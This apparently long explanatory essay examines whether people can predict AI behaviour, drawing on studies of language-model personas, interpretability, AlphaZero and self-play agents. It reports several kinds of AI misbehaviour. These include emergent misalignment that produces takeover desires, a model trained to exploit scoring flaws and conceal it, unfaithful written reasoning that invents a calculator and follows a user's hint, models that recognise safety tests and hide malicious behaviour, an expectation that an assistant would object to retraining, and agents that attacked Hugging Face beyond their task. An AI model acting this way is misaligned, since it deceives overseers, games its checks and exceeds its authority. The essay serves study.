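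For highly capable language models, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder used a new setting or a new way of asking the question that they had not used to fit the statistical model.

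This evidence suggests that the intentional stance works better as language models become more capable, which we would not expect if greater ability simply made them stranger. But the predictor was a statistical model fitted to many responses, and a person would have far less data. The researchers also told the language models what counted as a good decision, so we can learn little from the experiment about how to discover a system's goals. They also found that a language model's belief could shift while it reasoned, so two copies that have reasoned separately may need separate predictions.

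### How well people do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to lead to a revision.

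People generalised about a model in fairly regular ways, much as they might about a person. If it got a chemistry question wrong, they tended to revise their estimate of how well it would do on a question about metabolism. Language models often did not fit these expectations. Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, had a mix of abilities that few people have. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic, and it kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match but got an almost identical problem wrong.

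Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models on how well they matched expectations. They trained a small language model on the survey data to estimate what people would believe, and scored each judgement as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the person's estimated confidence that the answer will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The weight α sets how much doubting wrong answers counts relative to trusting right ones. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when α was 1 but came last when α was 99, a value that suits someone who would only use a model if she was at least 99% sure its answer would be right.

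Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes are serious, but the difference was tiny. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4's score was 0.379 and the best model's was 0.392. When mistakes count this heavily, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. It implies that people would have been a little over 60% confident in those wrong answers whichever model gave them, so they would have trusted all eight models too much.

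*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the predictions were yes-or-no. On follow-up questions that reversed an assumption of the original question, people got only 36% right without explanations and 40% with them.

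The sample was small, and both experiments used models that are now well out of date. People may also have become better at this since then, as Vafa and colleagues point out. But an explanation that adds a lot of confidence and very little accuracy could be worse than no explanation, because it would make people less likely to check.

Experts have made mistakes too. In 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky suggested in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to people. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, readers immediately noticed that ChatGPT could interpret the sentence correctly. Chomsky was using something like the design stance, inferring what the program could do from the kind of machine he thought it was.

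The essay compares such mistakes with early research on gibbons, which seemed unable to use tools. Experimenters had laid the tools on the ground, but gibbons live in trees and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. When the tools hung from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Similarly, GPT-3 often failed mathematical word problems until someone added "Let's think step by step" to the question. A person who had seen only the failures would have predicted that GPT-3 would keep failing.

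An observer's assumptions can also influence how a language model responds. Janus, the shared pen name of a couple who have spent long hours experimenting with these models, told the essay's author that a user's assumptions affect everything the user types and that the model picks them up. Someone who expects a simple machine may therefore get simple answers and take them as confirmation.

### The assistant as a character

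Marks and colleagues recommend using everyday psychology to predict an AI's behaviour, even though people's ordinary expectations often fail. They do so because, on their persona selection model, the assistant is a character drawn from the training text, and everyday psychology can apply to the character even if it doesn't apply to the network. For example, if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can also expect it to object to retraining that would make it answer them.

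The theory also makes claims about how training changes an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and others trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards the model expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, though the training had involved neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Experts do not seem to have expected it, and Marks and colleagues list it among several surprising results, because insecure code has no apparent connection with taking over the world.

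Marks and colleagues explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned by asking what sort of person would do what the model learned to do. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code without telling them may well be malicious, so the training makes the assistant more like a malicious character. Writing insecure code is no sign of malice if the user asked for it, and models trained on examples with such requests don't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s.

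Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could have predicted these results by thinking about people. But explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. Everyday psychology could have explained the opposite result almost as well, because plenty of programmers write insecure code out of carelessness and mean no harm.

A harder test of the theory is whether developers can use it to decide what to change. If the assistant takes after characters in its training text, the way that text portrays AI should affect how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and others in which more descriptions of badly behaved AIs in the training text made the assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

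Predicting an AI's behaviour may partly depend on knowing how AIs behave in fiction. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's further training encouraged this particular goal. A science-fiction reader would probably have been more likely than a psychologist to guess it.

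Marks and colleagues judge how complete the theory is by asking whether the system could still surprise someone who fully understood the assistant's character. If the network is a neutral simulator, all the goals belong to the character, and that person should see few surprises beyond errors of ability. But the network might have alien goals of its own and play the character only while this served them. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training for user engagement gives the network a simple mechanism that switches characters until one holds the user's attention. Every reply would then sound like something a person might say, although none of the characters wanted to keep the user engaged.

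One experiment by Marks and colleagues is some evidence against the idea of a purely neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the assistant likes, a probability problem about dice, and one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, even though it was continuing the user's words, not the assistant's. Before further training, the same network typically gave the two results about equal probability across variants of the test. Marks and colleagues don't think that observations like this settle the question.

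### Whether the character will last

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that such a character will survive enough further training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he mentions the persona selection model as an example of steering a network towards the well-behaved part of its training text. He argues that a model might start out with thoughts that seem to fit human values, but if developers then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to reach them. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably showed this happening.

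This would make prediction harder, because the assistant would still sound like the same conscientious character while the objective increasingly determined what it did. Everyday psychology would still help somewhat, since people know motivated reasoning from one another. A customer discounts a salesman's reasons because she knows he earns a commission. To do the same with an AI, she would have to know what its training rewarded, and users rarely know that.

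Pachocki gives another example from OpenAI. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they followed a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). But they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. A person too scrupulous to trick an employee would probably also hesitate to break into the employer's computers, so someone judging the agents by human standards could have wrongly expected them to hesitate too.

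Marks and colleagues accept part of this worry. They expect that training a network much further would give it more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Developers did increase this training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the impression that their theory predicted assistants' behaviour at least as well afterwards, but they are judging their own theory and offer no measurements. Pachocki offers none either, though he writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training and that the results of its large training runs sometimes surprise it. If developers cannot predict what a round of training will do, outsiders who know only the previous version are unlikely to do better.

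### Prediction without empathy

The philosopher Brittney Currie thinks ChatGPT has no point of view for anyone to take up. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) considers three standard accounts of empathy. On one, empathy means responding to another's emotions, and Currie argues that ChatGPT has none to respond to. On another, it means understanding what others value in the particular way they value it, which is impossible with ChatGPT because it values nothing.

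To explain this kind of valuing, Currie imagines Sarah, an activist who must choose between staying in her Californian beach community and leaving to study environmental law. To understand Sarah, one has to see what this community means to her, not just know that she values community in general.

On the remaining account, empathy means grasping another's beliefs. Currie argues that ChatGPT has no beliefs either, because it has no attitude about whether any sentence is true. This argument rests partly on the claim that ChatGPT only links words by statistical association. That claim is open to dispute because, according to the Asterisk essay, when researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also began recommending the tower to visitors to Italy.

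Even if Currie is right about all three, prediction could still succeed. She grants that ChatGPT typically gives the same answer to the same question, and denies only that this amounts to belief. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, she holds that a real belief also shows in related behaviour. For example, someone who believes that women are as intelligent as men isn't surprised when a woman says something clever. But consistent answers are still useful for predicting what ChatGPT will say next. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models are consistent in a somewhat broader way, since one inferred belief predicted their estimates, decisions and bets, though this is still far narrower than the consistency Currie expects of a real belief.

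Currie also accepts that people can imagine the goals of characters in novels. If the assistant is something like a character in a story, people could take the character's point of view even though the network has none. Readers can foresee that Othello will act on his jealousy even though Othello does not exist.

When empathy fails, we can't infer that an AI feels what a person in its place would feel, but we don't always need that inference to predict what it will do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and Marks and colleagues report that its reasoning and decisions seem to get worse when it does. A spectator who took the panic at face value would rightly expect worse play, whether or not Gemini felt anything, but she would have less reason to expect a short break to calm it down.

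## Studying an AI's internal workings and learning its concepts

Predicting an AI from its goals, or by treating it as a character, relies only on what it says and does. Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations, which makes it a fairly direct test of the human half of premise 3. If people can learn to understand an alien mind where their intuition fails, interpretability is one of the most likely ways to do it.

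An AI is in some respects much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every number a network computes, run the same input as often as they like, and change one internal value while leaving the rest alone. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person. The main difficulty with an AI is working out what the numbers mean.

### From recorded activity to a tested explanation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains many artificial neurons, simple units that respond to the activity of earlier ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a neuron typically has several seemingly unrelated functions. One likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes a model's internal workings harder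 to study than if each neuron stood for one thing.

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To separate the neurons' functions, they trained a second network to imitate the model. The second network uses 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed this technique on an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading passages in which it is active. One feature responds to passages about law and government in Texas.

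Researchers then trace how features affect one another on a particular prompt. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas increased the activity of features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The Dallas features also contributed directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both two-step reasoning and a direct association.

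This is only a hypothesis so far, because the tracing describes the imitation and not Claude itself. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had named each group of features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

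Interventions like these can show whether some activity helps produce a result, which the brain scans of disgust could not do. If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them would not have changed it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model can plan a rhyme in advance, as a poet might, even though it produces one token at a time. After a line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for a different final word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

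### How a Claude model adds two numbers

Children usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku does it differently. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. At the same time, another set works out the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

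Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer exchange too, and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its connections. The model therefore describes the method a person would have used.

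A user could easily miss the difference. Suppose the model's rough estimate were too low and it answered 85. A pupil who forgot to carry the 1 would make the same mistake, so a teacher would probably think the error confirmed the model's explanation.

The internal account also explained behaviour that has little to do with sums. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 became active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998. People would probably not have connected these cases by imagining themselves in the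 model's place.

Researchers have learned something about the non-human way language models do arithmetic, but they have not agreed on how to describe it. Lindsey and colleagues mention two accounts. Nikankin and others think that models rely on a loose collection of rules of thumb, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some models represent numbers along a helix and add them much as one turns the hand of a clock. These accounts could describe different models, or different levels of the same process.

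### Reading what models write about their reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always show how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found one example in which it did and two in which it did not. If it always did, people could understand these systems by reading it, without studying their internal workings.

In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the tracing showed that it did. Next it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and apparently guessed. In the last example, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It wrote 0.8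 as the cosine and then presented 4 as the result of its calculation.

The researchers checked this by suggesting other answers. The written working then led to each suggested answer, but suggesting a wrong answer to the square-root problem did not change the result. An ordinary user could run this check without seeing inside the model, but only if she suspected that the hint was responsible.

Pachocki reported in September 2026 that written reasoning was still critical to OpenAI's study of its newest models, the Astra class, but that the company could rely on it less and less.

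Internal evidence can sometimes reveal what a model has learned not to disclose. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring used to train AI systems, and not to disclose that it did so. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same remarks outside a conversation. One flaw was that the scoring favoured poems ending with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the flaws reduced the model's chance of beginning such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

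This was easier than finding an unknown goal, because the researchers knew what the model had learned and could look for related features. Still, few people would have guessed that the feature would be active in every conversation, even those where the model had no opportunity to use it.

### A workspace for thoughts that can be put into words

According to global workspace theory, an influential account of the human mind, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without our awareness. A thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something in Claude models that does the same job.

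They started from what a model is disposed to say. At each position in the text, a language model keeps a running record, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the record would affect the final record at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub>, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

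Here *h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the record at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final, t′</sub> is the record at the last layer and position *t*′. Multiplying a record by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of the words that record would, on average, lead the model to say sooner or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

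When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. As it counted, the top words on the list included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer.

J-space is the researchers' name for the set of internal states that a few of these words can describe. They had selected these states for being easy to put into words, which is one of the properties people associate with conscious thoughts. They then tested the J-space for other such properties, including whether a model could hold a concept there on request, reason with it and use it for different tasks.

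Some of these tests swapped one concept for another inside the model. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, once the concept of France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. With the J-space suppressed, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

The theory also led to a prediction about training. If a model reasons using concepts that it might later express, then training it to say something different when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when they stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when they did not interrupt it, though they had not trained that directly. Suppressing the new concepts in the J-space largely undid the improvement.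 The prediction could have failed, so this is fairly good evidence for the theory.

The J-space resembles the human workspace mainly in what it does. It works only in a band of middle layers, holds a small part of what the model represents, and has unusually broad connections to the rest of the network. But Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors competing to enter it. The sharing they observed happens in a single pass through the layers, whereas signals in the brain loop back through the workspace. The researchers also do not know whether concepts enter the J-space with the sudden "ignition" that the theory describes in people.

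In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, write that Anthropic's report was still changing as they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions. This makes the report less likely to misdescribe the theory, but it also means they were not independently assessing a finished study. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and adds that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

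If these results hold up, language models have a less alien architecture than one would expect from their hardware. But the lens finds only states that correspond to words, so it picks out the part of the network that people are most likely to recognise. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The lens also works one token at a time, so it can miss concepts that span several tokens, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

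Within that part, it reveals things that would help people predict the model. After Claude was trained as an assistant, its J-space contained signs of concern for safety while it was still reading a user's message, and marked replies as "fictional" when Claude was playing someone else. This fits the persona selection model fairly well. During some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake", apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Suppressing these words sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had missed. Someone who had only watched the model behave well in such a test would have trusted it too much.

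### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against copies of itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. This is more surprising than finding human concepts in a system that learned from human writing.

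Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They began with positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a pattern of internal activity, *v*, that was at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation:

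minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub>⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub>⁻ at every move *t*

In this formula, *z*<sub>t</sub>⁺ is the network's activity at move *t* of the preferred continuation and *z*<sub>t</sub>⁻ is its activity in a worse one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s components, favours patterns with few nonzero components, which are more likely to capture a single idea. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

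This produced many candidate concepts, but some were already known to people or applied to only one position. The researchers first checked whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

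The researchers then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the network's activity on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages. Many of the rest may have been old or useless ideas, so a rejected concept was not necessarily beyond human understanding.

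Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best move in puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so the test measured how well they matched the program.

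| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. This standard error looks too small. If the concepts are treated as independent, the variation in their results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even then, chance would not usually produce a gain this large.

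A more serious weakness is that the study describes no control group. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions and then taken the same final test. The network pupil did get this comparison, and it learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept. Without the same comparison for the players, we can't rule out that they improved because they realised the puzzles called for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

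In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved its bishop further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so the seemingly wasteful detour let White give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching, and two out of four new ones afterwards.

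He was familiar with provoking a weakness and with sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero combined them in a way he found unnatural. An alien concept made of familiar parts may be easier to learn than one with no familiar parts.

### Explanations that miss things or mislead

These successes are a favourable selection. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They found signs of planning in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the features the researchers used may have failed to show it.

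The method also does not explain attention, the process that moves information from one part of the text to another. In the cosine example, it could show that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, but not why the model had used that answer. The missing explanation may be more useful to someone who wants to know when the model will do this again.

An explanation can also fit the model's answers and still be wrong about the mechanism. The imitation network might produce the same output as the original in a different way, so a chain of influences found by tracing may not exist in Claude. Interventions catch some of these mistakes, but a change may appear to have the predicted effect for a reason other than the one the explanation gives. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite possibly miss a computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing alarming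 in a model should only slightly reduce suspicion of it.

Pachocki compares this research to neuroscience. He writes that researchers can learn about small mechanisms inside an AI, but that no description people can fully understand yet captures its overall action. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to predict. If they know how a model handles last digits, they can predict some of its answers in a table of dates. But to know that the model has no hidden goal, they would need to be confident about everything they had not examined.

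Concepts with no human counterpart are harder still, because researchers usually identify a feature by looking for what the passages that activate it have in common. If they can't see a common theme, they can't name the feature. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like existing ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. They avoided this problem by teaching from examples.

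That worked in chess partly because the researchers could give some of the world's best players puzzles with definite answers. If an AI had an equally unfamiliar idea about how to run a company, the people learning it might wait years to find out whether they had understood it.

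## AI systems that learned without human examples: chess, Diplomacy and shared cooking

Premise 2 claims that an AI with an alien mind may begin without an efficient model of people. Nobody has built the kind of AI that Sotala had in mind, so nobody can test the premise on it. The closest existing systems are trained by self-play, which means they learn by playing against or with copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did. If such systems still predicted people well, premise 2 would look doubtful.

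### Two drivers on a narrow road

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road. If both drivers keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise they crash and each scores 0.

A developer trains an AI driver by pairing it with a copy of itself, and each scores 1 point when both keep to the same side of the road. At first the AI chooses sides at random, but by chance it soon keeps left 60% of the time. Keeping left now earns the other copy 0.6 points on average and keeping right earns it 0.4, so training pushes both towards the left until they always keep left and always get the maximum score. The developer then puts the AI on a road in France, where people drive on the right, and it crashes every time, while a driver who chose sides by tossing a coin would have crashed half the time.

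More self-play wouldn't help, since the AI already plays perfectly with a copy of itself. The rules favour neither side, so it can't work out from them which side people use, but learning that one fact would solve the problem.

Real tasks can have far more than two conventions. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that people may use only a few of the many possible ways to cooperate, and that even unlimited computing power does not guarantee that self-play will find those few. As an example, they say that an AI that learned a cooperative game by exchanging messages with its copies would almost certainly not end up using English.

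Self-play is much safer in a two-player game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In principle, it leads to a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided the game favours neither side. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why wrong expectations do less harm in competition. In the competitive game, the AI assumes that its opponent will play perfectly, so it chooses the safe option and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes that its partner will help it reach the best outcome, worth 8. When the human makes a mistake, the team gets 1.

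### Predicting a chess player's next move

In chess, researchers can measure how well a program plays separately from how well it predicts people's moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often programs chose the move a person had made. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525 and about one player in ten was above 2000. They sorted the games into nine groups by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 from each. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

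They compared three families of programs. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searched through possible continuations and judged the resulting positions by rules that human experts had written. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. Maia was a neural network much like Leela's, but the researchers trained it to predict the next move in human games. They trained a separate version for each rating group, each on 12 million games.

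| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, early in its training | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, a strong version | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, the strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, shallowest search | 1900 | 39.1% |
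| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 1900 | 41.1% |

Leela is a better test of premise 2 than Stockfish, because Stockfish's rules came from people. At best, Leela predicted 46% of human players' moves. That equals Maia's worst result, from using the version trained on 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated players.

Still, 46% is far better than chance. A position typically offers 20 or more legal moves, so random guesses would be right about one time in 20. Some positions have only one good move, and people often find it. Leela could therefore predict many human moves just by identifying good moves, much as Anna could predict that the computer would take her queen. A system that starts with no data about people may still have a rough model of them if it understands what they are trying to do.

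This model was least useful for predicting people's mistakes. A strong version of Leela, though not the strongest, matched about 40% of players' moves whether they were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

It was no better suited to one level of player than to another. Limiting how far Stockfish could search made it play worse, but it didn't get better at predicting weak players' moves, because its mistakes were not the ones people make. Maia predicted even people's blunders better than Leela did.

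Letting Maia calculate ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. People playing a fast game presumably often choose the move that looks natural without working out where it leads.

Later systems have improved on these results. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one network that adjusts to both players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. Maia matched 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a rival system, Allie, 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%. GPT-3.5, a general language model, had matched 53.7%.

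It is hard to say how good 57% is, because nobody knows how predictable the players are. Two people with the same rating may choose differently, and so may one person on different days. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one player's games made Maia 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate for that player, but this required at least 5,000 games. A later method, described in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts by finding known players who resemble the new one, and *Matilda* reports that it needs only about 20 games.

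Monroe and colleagues also trained their network design on self-play games to choose strong moves. The resulting network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Essentially the same design therefore produced both a superhuman player and the most accurate predictor of human moves. The two trained networks may well represent chess differently, but the result suggests that a system's initial model of people depends more on its training data than on its network design.

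### Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. The researchers studied the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to infer each other's plans from their moves. Their agent learned from more than 150,000 human games before it began self-play.

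In Diplomacy, players write their orders separately and reveal them at the same time. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but one has to attack while the other gives support, and the support works only if it exactly matches the attack. They face the same problem as the two drivers, with many more options.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to ally with, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after adjusting for luck.

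The results were different in the seven-player game, where an equal share of the points would have been 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, got 11.0%. One SearchBot against six DORAs did far worse, with 1.1%. DORA evidently played well among copies of itself, but much of this skill didn't help among agents with human habits. Against six copies of Paquette's weaker agent, DORA got 22.8%, so skill could partly make up for unfamiliar habits, but SearchBot got 49.4% against the same opponents.

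DORA even had trouble with other versions of itself. The researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point, then put one agent from each run in games with six from the other. The lone agents scored 3.2% and 7.5%. Both runs used the same design, training method and rules, and no human habits were involved, so DORA's difficulty was not specific to people. Self-play had taught it to deal with one kind of player, and it had trouble with almost any other kind.

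One remedy is to start with human games and then improve through self-play. This helped a great deal, and an agent trained this way scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. But the researchers got their best results by stopping the training early and never updating the part of the agent that suggested human-like moves. Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that without such limits, agents matched human moves less and less often as self-play continued, even if they had started by imitating people. This resembles Sotala's suggestion that an upload might stop understanding ordinary people after modifying itself.

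The 2022 method keeps human play as an anchor throughout training. Each simulated player tries to maximise

*u*(π) − λ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, which gives the probability that it chooses each action, and *u*(π) is its expected score. The policy τ imitates human play, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far π departs from it. The constant λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. If several plans are equally good, the player chooses among them in the same proportions as people do. If an unusual plan is much better, the player will adopt it unless λ is very large.

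The resulting agent, Diplodocus, modelled the other players with a range of λ values but used a low value for itself. It therefore predicted fairly human behaviour from others while playing more freely, so it didn't have to behave just like people to anticipate them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, averaging 27% and 26% of the points. DORA came 32nd with 13%, close to the 14% that an equal split among seven players would give. Its play against people was therefore mediocre, although it had been superhuman with only one opponent. The researchers warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the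 best people.

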